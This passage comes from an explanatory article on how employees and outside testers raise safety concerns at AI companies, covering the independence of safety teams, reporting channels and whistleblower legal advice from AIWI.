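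A formal part in release decisions could help more than any open-door policy, because raising objections would then be a safety team's job. NASA's Technical Authorities have this role, but their funding does not come from the projects they oversee. An AI company controls its safety teams' budgets and judges whether it has crossed its own limits. AIWI notes that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached the level of risk at which OpenAI had promised to pause development, but at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack had reached that level.

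### Who weighs the concern

In both settings, the people who judge a concern usually work for those who want the product released. Transformer objected in 2025 that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute. The investigators' independence varies. In 2025 xAI said its whistleblowing function needed management's approval to start an investigation. OpenAI said its function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. These are the companies' own descriptions, and no outsider has published a check of them.

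Outside testers have a similar problem. They don't report to the company's managers, but they need its permission to see the next model. Labenz says that when OpenAI removed him, it also effectively threatened the access of METR, which he had begun to help. Koch said in 2025 that it was unclear whether testing organisations could use the companies' internal channels.

### Raise it first, or see a lawyer first

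Internal channels may well work better at AI companies than at a typical manufacturer. Researchers argue as part of their work, so taking a disagreement to a more senior colleague is normal. Many insiders told Koch that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would fix a glaring problem once someone pointed it out. Marks says that more senior employees are more worried. Companies also compete hard for a small number of researchers, and Labenz expects that better policies on raising concerns could help attract them.

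These are reasons to think managers will listen, but managers may still not change course. Coxon complained that Anthropic staff understood the danger but carried on because they expected less careful rivals to get there first. Insiders' confidence also applies to clear problems, while Koch finds that unclear concerns are the hardest.

AIWI advises staff to get legal and expert help before raising anything, even internally. People often become whistleblowers without noticing. For example, a manager dismisses a concern, the employee takes it one level up, and a bad performance review follows. By then, the employee's legal protection may depend on what they have already written. Koch describes a Google employee who lost his job after raising concerns about research misconduct. His emails happened to include the word "fraud", which helped him claim whistleblower protection, and Google eventually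 settled. Koch also says that someone who goes public before reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission may lose the right to a reward.

A lawyer can't tell a researcher whether a model is dangerous, and insiders told Koch they doubted that lawyers would understand the problem. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to fill this gap by passing anonymous questions, with confidential details removed, to independent experts. Companies would also lose much of the open debate that makes their channels promising if every researcher saw a lawyer before disagreeing with a manager.

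A sensible compromise is to argue freely about ordinary technical questions, but to get advice before going over a manager's head, alleging a rule violation, or speaking to outsiders. There is little evidence on whether the advice improves outcomes. AIWI could confirm that three of its six named whistleblowers had legal support, and it thinks the true number is higher.
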